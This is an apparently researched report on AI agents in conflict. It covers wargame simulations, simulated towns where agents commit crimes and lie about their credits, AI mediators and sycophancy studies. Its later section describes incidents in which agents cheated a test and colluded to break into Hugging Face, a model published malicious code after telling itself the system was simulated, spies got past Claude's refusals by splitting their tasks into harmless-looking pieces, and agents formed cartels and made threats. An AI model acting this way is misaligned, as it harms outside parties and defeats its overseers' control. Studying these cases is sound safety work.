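Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 avoided escalation even as it lost ground, and its rivals learned that they could pressure it. In every game with a deadline, it reached the level of nuclear strikes. In one game, it was losing a contest for mineral deposits on the final turn. It reasoned that using a nuclear weapon was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", so it launched a limited strike and won.

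A losing player can hope to recover later if a game has no deadline, but on the last turn, waiting means losing. GPT-5.2's rivals had judged it by its earlier restraint, and just before it struck, some predicted that it would hold back again. A developer who tested the model only in games without a deadline could make the same mistake.

GPT-5.2 won six of its twelve games against the other models, and all six wins came in the eight games with a deadline. Luck alone is an unlikely explanation, even with so few games, because if the wins had been distributed at random, the chance of none falling in the four games without a deadline would be only about 3%.

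But the deadline may not have been the cause, because the games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios. In one, failure to strike first meant "certain destruction". In another, the leader was instructed to consider all options because the regime's survival was at stake. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Running the same crisis with and without a time limit would be a better test.

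### Five towns

Agents can also come into conflict without being assigned an opponent. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns with ten agents each, which ran for up to 15 days. The researchers work for Emergence AI, which built the simulation. Four towns each used a different model for all ten agents, and the fifth mixed the four models.

Every agent had a profession, such as scientist, explorer or conflict mediator. Its energy fell constantly, and it died if the energy ran out. Recharging cost credits, and each agent began with only three. To earn more, the agents periodically presented their achievements and voted on who deserved a reward. They could also pass laws if at least 70% of them agreed, and they could vote to remove a member of the town. The rules made theft, violence and arson crimes, but the agents had tools to commit all three.

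The company's own account, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, gives these crime figures, and the paper gives the number of survivors:

| Model | Crimes | Survivors out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, after about four days |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0, within seven days |
| All four models | 352 | 3 |

The number of agents who survived was a poor measure of how peaceful a town was. All ten Gemini agents survived the run with the most crimes, while the GPT-5 mini agents hardly harmed anyone but died because they failed to do what they needed to survive. Grok's town had far fewer crimes in total than Gemini's because it lasted only about four days; both averaged roughly 46 crimes a day. In the mixed town, crime levelled off around the time seven of the ten agents had died, so the later calm may have had little to do with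 restraint.

The Claude town was orderly, but its agents weren't always honest. Akkil and colleagues checked suspicious statements against the town's records and confirmed 18 cases in which a Claude agent claimed to be out of credits while it still had some. That was the most in any town; the mixed town had seven, Grok's had four and Gemini's had three. But an agent that sent the same lie to five others was counted five times, and Claude's ten agents were active for much longer than Grok's. The Claude and Grok towns had similar rates, at roughly one case per agent every eight to ten days.

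The Claude agents also rarely disagreed with each other. Of the 332 votes they cast on 58 proposals, 98% were in favour, which Emergence AI calls a "rubber-stamp dynamic". It is therefore hard to tell from this town how Claude agents would handle a serious disagreement among themselves.

### Claude agents among other models

Emergence AI reports that Claude agents committed crimes in the mixed town but none in their own, and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its neighbours. The paper shows that this finding is based on three acts by one agent.

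The mixed town had two Claude agents, Kade and Lovely. Lovely never broke the rules. Kade broke them three times in 4,122 actions, threatening a Gemini agent called Flora once and stealing from it twice. All three violations came after Flora had twice burned down Kade's home and the town library. This seems more like retaliation than a new habit, since Kade targeted only the agent that had attacked it. Nobody burned down any houses in the Claude town, so its agents had no similar reason to retaliate.

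Grok agents changed much more, in the opposite direction. In their own town, 4.6% of their actions were violations, compared with 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues think calmer neighbours may have restrained them. But the mixed town had only three Grok agents, who held three of the ten professions, and some professions were more peaceful than others.

The conflict mediator's prompt, for instance, told it to "manufacture productive conflict" and listed physical confrontation among its methods. In the Grok town, the mediator got into a fistfight within hours of the start, and the resource strategist soon robbed it. In the mixed town, Gemini agents held both roles, so the Grok agents there might have behaved better partly because their jobs were less provocative.

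Other instructions also made crime more likely. Every agent's prompt mentioned punching and intimidating others as ways to gain influence, but also said that violence was a crime. The arson tool's description said to use it only if the character was "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". These prompts may explain why there was so much crime overall. They alone cannot explain why Claude's town had no crimes and Gemini's had hundreds, because the four single-model towns had the same prompts.

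The company says it ran each town several times and saw the same general pattern each time. However, it published figures from only one run of each, and some of them conflict. The paper reports 237 crimes in the mixed town, while the company's account reports 352. The paper also says in one place that Flora started 28 fires and in another that it started 56. Errors of this size are too small to explain the gap between Claude's town and Gemini's, but they could matter a great deal for a finding that depends on three acts.

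### Fighting without a drive to fight

Anthropic's software dispute is the clearest evidence that assigned goals can be enough to start a conflict. The agents were identical and had no rank to defend, and nobody had told them to compete. They resorted to sabotage because each copy's success undid the others' work. This fits Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument that an agent with an ordinary goal has reason to remove obstacles to it.

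The other two simulations are weaker evidence for that argument, because their designers built in some of the motives. Payne told his models that they were national leaders whose countries were in danger, and the agents in the towns were told they would die if their energy ran out. An agent that fights to survive after such a prompt has not worked out for itself that survival is useful.

Zador and LeCun could reply that people chose all these goals and could have chosen better ones. That is true, but the instructions to rewrite a program did not mention sabotage. In a large company, two employees could easily give their agents incompatible tasks without knowing it.

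It is harder to rule out that the models were imitating human conflicts. Their training included many accounts of the Cold War, and Payne's scenarios closely resembled it. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently in the same scenarios, so the setting cannot have determined what they did. But each model could have been imitating a different kind of Cold War leader. Imitation is a less obvious explanation for the software dispute, which did not resemble a famous conflict, although people have also written about plenty of quarrels between colleagues.

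### Are more capable models more peaceful?

Better models may fight less. Mythos 5 made peace far more reliably than Opus 4.6 did, and it also seems harder to fool than some other models. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 continued to choose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. An agent that is harder to fool should be less likely to misjudge a rival's strength or fall for a bluff.

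But an agent can also use its understanding of a rival to win. In Payne's games, Claude Sonnet 4 predicted its opponents' moves more accurately than the other two models did, and it reached the level of nuclear strikes more often, in 86% of its games. In at least one game, it described the danger of an escalating spiral and then escalated anyway to avoid seeming weak.

The same model can also behave very differently in different settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed no crimes in its own town, yet it was one of the two models that mostly ended the software dispute by force or failed to settle it. This may be because the town labelled theft, violence and arson as crimes, whereas an agent in the software dispute had to recognise for itself that it was harming a colleague. Gemini 3 Flash was more consistent, as it was erratic and aggressive in Payne's games and committed hundreds of crimes in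 its town.

A model's good behaviour in one simulation is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in another. Testing the same models in the same dispute while changing one rule at a time would help. Payne has published the code for his game, so other researchers could make the destruction hurt both sides, let them divide the territory by agreement, and see whether the models still refused to make any concessions.

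## Trials of AI as mediator and adviser in human disputes

While the simulations involved disputes between AI agents, other researchers have studied disputes between people in which an AI system either helps both sides settle or advises one of them.

### A dispute over a basketball jersey

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, asked 164 people to play an online seller in a dispute with a buyer. The buyer had ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew, believed the wrong one had arrived, and wanted a refund. The seller said the buyer had misread the listing. Each had posted a bad review of the other. They had to decide on the refund, whether each review would stay up, and who, if anyone, would apologise.

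The buyer was always GPT-4o, though the sellers learned this only afterwards. In some disputes, the mediator was a second AI system, running on two versions of GPT-5, which followed the chat and could post a message after each turn. In others, the mediator was an untrained person recruited online. The rest had no mediator. Both kinds of mediator had the same instructions and could see how much each side cared about each issue.

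About half of the disputes ended in an *impasse*, meaning that one side walked away without an agreement:

| Mediator | Disputes | Impasses | Impasse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 26 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 32 | 54.2% |
| Untrained person | 50 | 29 | 58.0% |

These differences are not statistically significant (*p* = 0.53). If the mediators had no effect, differences at least this large would turn up about half the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between AI and human mediators runs from about 8 percentage points worse for the AI to 30 points better. The trial would have needed about 340 disputes in each group to reliably detect a real difference of the size observed. It therefore neither shows that AI mediators help people reach agreement nor rules out a useful effect.

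If either side walked away, both earned nothing, while a seller who got the best possible deal earned a $3 bonus. Rational parties, as Fearon describes them, would always have settled, yet 87 of the 164 disputes ended in impasse. When people play both roles in this dispute, only about one in five ends that way. Hale and Gratch used an AI buyer partly to produce more angry disputes for the mediators. The buyer could also walk away, so the impasse rates partly measure how readily GPT-4o does so.

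### How a trade can benefit both sides

One of the disputes came close to a settlement. The human mediator asked whether the seller would give a refund if the buyer returned the jersey. The seller agreed, but wanted the buyer to take down their review and apologise. The buyer was willing to return the jersey but wanted the seller's review removed too, and refused to apologise. The seller replied, "I don't negotiate with customers like this", and the buyer walked away.

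Before each dispute, the two sides had divided 100 points among the issues according to how much they cared about them. The buyer always gave 57 points to a refund, 16 to getting the seller's review removed, 14 to keeping its own review up and 13 to an apology. The average seller gave about 39 points to avoiding a refund, 30 to getting the buyer's review removed, 16 to keeping the seller's own review up and 15 to an apology. For a seller with these priorities, some possible outcomes without apologies would be worth:

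| Outcome | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| One side walks away | 0 | 0 |
| Partial refund, both reviews stay up | 42.5 | 35.5 |
| Full refund, only the buyer's review comes down | 57 | 46 |

Both sides do better with the full refund, although the partial refund looks like a natural compromise. The seller gives up another 19.5 points in money but gains 30 when the buyer removes a damaging review. The buyer loses 14 points by giving up the review but gains 28.5 from the rest of the refund. Their aims clash on every issue, but they can trade because they care about the issues to different degrees.

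The AI mediators suggested trade-offs at 38% of the points where they could have spoken, compared with 7% for the human mediators. One AI message, for example, proposed either an apology in exchange for store credit and the removal of a review, or a full refund with neutral reviews on both sides. A typical message from a human mediator just said that both parties would have to compromise.

When the two sides' priorities differed more, they seemed to score more points in total with an AI mediator than with a human one, but this result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* = 0.056). An impasse scored zero, so the total depends on both how many disputes ended in a deal and how good the deals were. The analysis left out disputes without a mediator, so it can't show that an AI mediator is better than none.

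The mediators also had the rare advantage of knowing both sides' priorities from the start. In most real disputes, these priorities are private, and much of a mediator's work is drawing them out.

### Calming people down

The average intensity of anger, fear and sadness in sellers' messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the AI mediator spoke. It did not fall significantly after human mediators spoke. Mediators tend to step in when people are most upset, and people may calm down anyway, so Hale and Gratch also had the AI mark the points in unmediated disputes where it would have spoken. The intensity did not fall significantly after those points either.

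A language model scored the emotions. Its scores correlated moderately with human ratings for anger (0.58), but barely for sadness (0.10) and fear (0.03). The AI mediator probably made sellers somewhat less angry, but the trial doesn't show that this led to more agreements. Hale and Gratch also say that such a system should be compared with trained mediators before it is used where the stakes are high.

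### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind built a different kind of mediator, which looks for a statement that a whole group can endorse. It is called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who emphasised the importance of communication in reaching mutual understanding. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), which several of the machine's developers co-wrote, explains how it works and assesses what it has achieved.

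Each member of a small group first writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system counts these predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the top statements. The members rank these statements and write critiques of the one that comes first. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the members vote again. The process takes about 15 minutes.

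In the experiments, the machine counts predicted votes with the Schulze method, which compares drafts in pairs. This helps it find compromises. Suppose five people are considering three drafts: lower the voting age now, keep it at 18, or try 16 in local elections first. Two people rank the first draft highest and two rank the second highest, but all four have the local trial as their second choice. The fifth person likes the trial best. If only first choices counted, the trial would come last. But three of the five prefer it to lowering the age now, and three prefer it to keeping the age at 18, so the Schulze method would choose the trial.

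In experiments published in 2024, British participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those written by people acting as mediators. The machine also produced its statements in seconds, while people took several minutes. The groups were less divided afterwards. The machine's first statements gave majority and minority opinions weight in proportion to their numbers, while its revised statements gave minority opinions more than a proportional share. The researchers found similar results in a sample chosen to represent the British population.

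Tessler and colleagues tested groups of at most five people. They caution that with a thousand people, a system that looks for the most widely endorsed statement might produce something bland, and it would be hard for anyone to check whether the statement reflected what people had written. They suggest dividing the thousand into a hundred groups of ten, finding common ground in each, and then combining the results in stages that people can inspect.

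The machine also relies on people saying what they really think. Because it uses rankings, nobody gains by exaggerating how strongly they feel about a draft. But someone who noticed that the revised statements gave extra weight to minority views might write harsher critiques than they believed. Tessler and colleagues leave open whether people would take part in good faith if the outcome affected real policy. The participants never spoke to one another, which probably made it easier to be candid but did little to build the trust that people may need to carry out an agreement.

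Endorsing a statement is also much easier than settling a dispute. The residents who disagreed about strict religious schooling might all accept a statement that parents' freedom and children's prospects both matter, and then vote as before. The statement could still help them see what they disagree about.

### AI in real disputes

Several online services already use AI in legal disputes. Cho, Zachry and McDonald (2025) describe three of them in *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration*. In India, SAMA predicts the outcomes of cases and suggests resolutions. In Brazil, +Acordo proposes settlements based on the details of a claim. In the Netherlands, Rechtwijzer collected each side's priorities and looked for points of agreement. The paper does not report whether people kept to the settlements.

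AI has helped peace mediators find out what the public thinks. In 2020, the United Nations consulted hundreds of people in Yemen, and later groups in Libya, using Remesh, a platform that collects people's statements and finds patterns in how others respond to them. Tessler and colleagues suggest that systems like theirs might one day help countries draft agreements, perhaps only in the early stages. Such tools could show negotiators which terms people would accept, but they couldn't make an army honor those terms, so Powell's commitment problem would remain.

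An AI mediator may also know too little about the people involved. Cho and colleagues interviewed 14 Wikipedia editors about a dispute on the site and showed them an AI summary of it. The editors wanted to know things like who had written what, how the participants had behaved and whether they had broken any rules. They said AI summaries often missed details specific to their community. A family or a village has even more history that nobody has written down.

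### Reordering a social-media feed

AI can also affect hostility between groups by choosing what people read. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested this on the social network X in the summer of 2024, a few months before the US presidential election (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). The 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who completed the study had installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds.

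A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of content, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of these. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved hostile posts down in some people's feeds and added extra ones to other people's, while comparison groups kept their ordinary feeds. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news site that they had not removed any posts.

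Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made these feelings 2.1 degrees warmer than in the comparison group, and seeing more made them 2.5 degrees colder. Both effects were only just statistically significant. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each effect equals about three years of change in hostility between the American parties. The final version of the study, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, appeared in *Science* in November 2025.

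People also reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale while scrolling through the calmer feeds, and about 5 points more with the hostile ones. By the end of the study, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on emotions. The extension added an average of 11 hostile posts a day in one group and moved 85 down in the other, yet the effects on warmth were about the same size. Adding a few hostile posts may therefore affect warmth as much as moving many down, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm this.

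This experiment used people's real feeds and assigned the changes at random, which most research on contact between groups has not done. But it measured feelings rather than behaviour, and only over a week. The same software made people warmer or colder depending on which posts its operators chose to promote. Neither change significantly affected how often people visited X or shared posts, so a platform might be able to show fewer hostile posts without losing much business.

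### Preparing for a quarrel with roommates

Professional mediators often talk to each side separately before bringing them together, to learn what each wants and help them think about the other side's position. Many skip this step because it takes time and money. In a survey of more than 1,000 mediators, 34% had no substantive conversations of this kind in civil cases, and 61% had none in family cases. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) tested whether AI could hold these conversations instead.

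In one study, 38 students prepared for an imaginary dispute with two roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty talked for 8 to 10 minutes with an AI system built on GPT-4o, and the other 18 talked to a professional mediator. Both groups came away with more trust in the mediator and more confidence that everyone could get a good outcome. Neither group felt significantly better prepared to understand the roommates' point of view. The AI system's estimates of the students' preferences had an average error about a third smaller than the professionals' estimates.

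But the AI also praised or agreed with the students much more than the professionals did. About 37% of its messages contained affirmation, compared with 19% of the professionals' messages. After talking to the AI, students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important, by 0.20 points on a five-point scale. Those who had talked to a professional rated them 0.36 points less important. People who care more about every issue have fewer things they are willing to trade. However, with so few students the difference could be due to chance, and the students did not go on to negotiate, so the study could not show whether it mattered.

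Bergen and Kraus then told the system to challenge vague answers and to ask questions such as what would happen if a roommate saw things completely differently. With 22 new students, the share of affirming messages fell to 17%. Students' trust in the mediator rose by 0.41 points, compared with 0.67 for the first version, and the increase was no longer statistically significant. The two groups were too small for a firm comparison, but people may trust an adviser less when it disagrees with them more.

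### When a chatbot takes your side

Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery by an AI system *sycophancy*. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how common sycophancy is and how it affects people who ask for advice about a quarrel.

The researchers first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them on average. The researchers also gave the models statements about deception, illegality and other harms, and 47% of the replies that took a clear position supported the action described. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), lists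 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which newer ones have since replaced, so these rates may no longer apply.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, they recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Afterwards they rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table compares people who received flattering replies with those who received critical ones:

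| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 (62% higher) | −1.34 (28% lower) |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 (43% higher) | −1.04 (21% lower) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

All of these differences were statistically significant, but the effects were smallest when people discussed their own conflicts. The tone of the reply made no significant difference to either rating. Telling people that the reply came from an AI rather than a human also made no significant difference, so labelling AI advice would probably not solve the problem.

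In the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified. There was no neutral version, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise rather than flattery making them less willing. But the flattering version endorsed people's actions about as often as ordinary commercial chatbots did, so the result is a reasonable estimate of how people's intentions would differ if their usual chatbot were much more critical.

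Being less willing to apologise isn't always a mistake, and some people in the live experiment may have been right about their conflicts. In the imagined quarrels, though, the forum had already judged the participant's side to be in the wrong. The flattering replies in the live chats were less likely to mention the other person or consider how that person saw the situation, which may partly explain the effect.

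After the live chats, people rated the flattering chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality than the critical version's and were 13% more willing to use it again. The two versions were about equally likely to be called objective or unbiased by the people who had talked to them. In the second experiment, flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective.

### What decides whether AI helps

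Flattery could make a dispute harder to settle, especially if both sides receive it. Suppose the farmer sues the rancher for $1,000 and has an even chance of winning, and each would have to spend $100 on lawyers. The farmer should accept anything above $400, and the rancher should pay anything below $600. If a chatbot persuades the farmer that his chance is 65%, he will want at least $550, but they can still settle. If another chatbot also persuades the rancher that the farmer's chance is only 35%, the rancher will pay no more than $450, and they will go to court. Cheng and colleagues measured how right people felt, not how likely they thought they were to win, but people who feel more in the right may well expect a judge to agree.

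If the same adviser instead told both the farmer and the rancher that the odds were even, the range from $400 to $600 would return. A shared adviser can also look for trades between them, as Hale and Gratch's mediators did. Two private advisers could do this only if they revealed their users' priorities to each other, and a user who wants a better price may not allow it.

An adviser that serves one side well may simply help that side win more. Bergen and Kraus cite a 2019 system that coached sellers during negotiations and raised their profits by nearly 60%. In a negotiation over price alone, any extra profit for the seller comes from the buyer. If both sides had such coaches, the advantages might cancel out, leaving the problem of rival principals that theorists have already described.

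The outcome also depends on what developers reward. If they train a system on users' ratings, the results of Cheng and colleagues suggest that it will learn to take the user's side, because people rate flattery highly. A mediator rewarded for the number of agreements could learn to press the weaker party to give in, since that may be the easiest way to get an agreement. A better measure would be whether both sides were still satisfied months later, but that takes much longer to collect than a rating at the end of a chat.

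None of these trials measured whether AI reduces serious conflict over time. Hale and Gratch's sellers argued with a stranger over an imaginary jersey and could lose at most a few dollars. The Habermas Machine's groups had no power to change the voting age, and Piccardi and colleagues altered people's feeds for only a week. The live chats run by Cheng and colleagues came closest to everyday life because the conflicts were real, but the researchers deliberately chose fairly minor kinds. They asked only one side how it felt, immediately after the chat, so nobody knows how many people later apologised.

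## What deployed systems have done

Participants in the mediation trials had little at stake. Outside those trials, AI agents have broken into the computers of companies unrelated to their tasks, and spies have used an AI model against their targets. Companies and governments also compete over AI itself.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each one to work alone.

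An agent stuck on an impossible task found a way to leave messages for other agents and asked for help. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents then used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

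The agents attacked Hugging Face to get information that the company had good reason to keep private. No person wanted this conflict, and the agents had nothing against the company. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The attack was also pointless. Agents had already worked out the hidden data by cheating, but they believed a scoring program would read the record of their work and reject the answer. Many hoped Hugging Face's files would show them how to fool the program. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have submitted what they had.

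### Why the agents joined

METR used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as seeking information about the scoring program or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as trying to help their peers or the group. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A second hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

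This resembles Chen's experiments, in which agents copied what their group did. But participation rose most steeply after one agent had shown that the attack could work, so some agents may have been responding to the opportunity more than to each other. Anderson (2026) points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The 90% figure is therefore weak evidence of how a typical agent would respond to the same invitation.

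The agents were generous to one another. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, because the results might help the others, and METR saw no sign of free-riding. The fighters in Choi and Bowles's simulation were hostile to outsiders as well as altruistic, but these agents harmed outsiders out of loyalty to their group, without any hostility.

Few agents resisted. OpenAI found that some left the board after deciding the attack was wrong, and that some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. METR found between three and six that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some thought it was not their job, and others saw no way to do it.

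One of the agents proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access. Another vetoed the idea because writing to a real person from a hacked machine would be a form of manipulation. Many agents on the same board took part in the break-in.

The agents also fought among themselves, overwriting each other's work and ignoring requests to pause, so they made rules about who owned a shared file and who could veto a change. In one team, the agent that owned a file stopped responding when the file disappeared. A teammate announced a countdown to replacing it, waited for objections and then posted a replacement. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate. The rules worked less well when an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan. The agents could keep some peace within their group while attacking people outside it, as Roth's New England colonists did.

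None of these agents was serving customers, and OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards that its public products have. In a later test, adding the instructions and software used in ChatGPT made agents less likely to break into other systems, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. The company now trains its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

That remedy also has risks. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams. But Anderson describes problems after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents and to run a business: in a simulated market, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened its rivals. This behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of a later model. Developers need agents that cooperate only with the right partners, which is harder than making them more or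 less cooperative overall.

### Agents acting alone

An AI agent acting alone can also attack outsiders. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which a single Claude model broke into real systems during a security exercise. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

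During an exercise, Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that everything around it was simulated. Anthropic at first thought the model sincerely believed this. But fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the earlier part of the exercise, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. So Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue with the task. People in a dispute often interpret evidence in their own favour in a similar way.

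Another of Anthropic's models stopped its attack as soon as it identified the target as real. That may have been luck, because when the researchers reran the episode from various points, the model usually continued the attack.

### Spies with an AI system

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage. Anthropic attributed the group to the Chinese state and said it had targeted about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. Claude helped one side in a conflict between the spies and the organisations whose secrets they wanted.

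Claude's training should have made it refuse, but according to Anderson, the group had Claude divide the campaign into tasks that looked harmless and gave these to separate Claude agents. Some of the policemen at Józefów refused to take part because they knew what they were about to do. An agent that sees only one harmless-looking piece of a crime has no reason to refuse, however good its values are. Screening people for cruelty would not have helped much either, since spying is an ordinary government job.

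These cases call for different remedies. Better alignment with OpenAI's intentions would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but an agent perfectly aligned with its user would have helped GTG-1002 even more.

### Can rival companies hold back?

The companies that build these systems compete for customers and for the most capable models, while the heads of several warn that the technology could be catastrophic. This competition may make it hard for the companies to agree to slow down, even if they all see the same danger.

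Suppose two companies face the same payoffs as the two countries that were deciding whether to arm: 3 each if both slow down, 1 each if both race, and 5 against nothing if only one races. Now add the risk of a disaster that would cost each of them 10. The table shows what a company can expect, depending on how likely racing is to cause the disaster:

| Chance of disaster if one races / both race | Rival slows: slow down or race? | Rival races: slow down or race? |
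|---|---|---|
| 10% / 15% | 3 or 4 | −1 or −0.5 |
| 30% / 35% | 3 or 2 | −3 or −2.5 |

With the smaller risk, each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. With the larger risk, each prefers to slow down if the other does, but still prefers to race if the other races. Agreeing that the danger is serious can therefore make restraint possible, but each company also needs to know that its rival is holding back.

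Outside inspectors could help provide that knowledge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to having independent evaluators work inside the company and called for the industry to coordinate its pace. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match the commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

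METR's investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI with access to more than a thousand records of the agents' actions and reasoning. The records were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Anthropic has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate Anthropic's own incidents for at least eight weeks.

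OpenAI could remove confidential information from METR's report, and METR acknowledges that it was wary of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. METR's investigators studied how models had behaved in past incidents, but a rival deciding whether to slow down would need to know how fast OpenAI was training its next model.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The accord covers internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, has no legal force and does not limit how fast companies can train models.

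OpenAI also held back on its own after the Hugging Face attack, pausing some of its training and postponing its largest planned run. It says this caused significant costs and delays. This is better evidence of concern than a speech, because a company only pretending to worry would be less willing to accept these losses. But OpenAI was dealing with a failure in its own systems, and it did not make the pause depend on what its rivals did. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). So far, companies have shown that they will pause to fix a problem, but not that they can bind one another to a slower pace.

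### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" wherever the Chinese one uses "AI".

US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in a November speech that the US and China expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

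Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi and President Biden had agreed on something similar for nuclear weapons two years earlier.

The new promise is broader but vague. Bessent also said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", without defining "major". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) says China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. Compliance would also be very hard to check. An officer who approved every target a machine suggested, spending two seconds on each, would arguably be involved in the decision, and a government could remove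 even that officer by changing the software.

The rivalry continued throughout. Three days before the meeting, the US government announced new limits on exports of advanced AI chips to stop Chinese companies from using them through data centres in other countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* lists Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil as the countries affected. China threatened countermeasures. The summit produced promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

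EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that, on the day he met Xi, Trump also told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Trump did say that AI had some bad elements and needed careful handling, so both leaders acknowledge a danger, but they may disagree about how large it is. In the example of the two companies, Trump's view could match the first row of the table and Xi's the second. Xi also has a reason besides safety to favour restraint, since a slower race would give China time to catch up.

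Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that two countries may each become less secure as they try harder to protect themselves through better technology, unless both accept common limits. Her view, as summarised by the newsletter AI Safety in China, is close to what Hobbes wrote about distrust. A warning channel can reduce part of this danger. If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese power company, a call from Washington might persuade Beijing that the break-in was an accident. The call would be more convincing if the two sides already knew each other's staff and methods.

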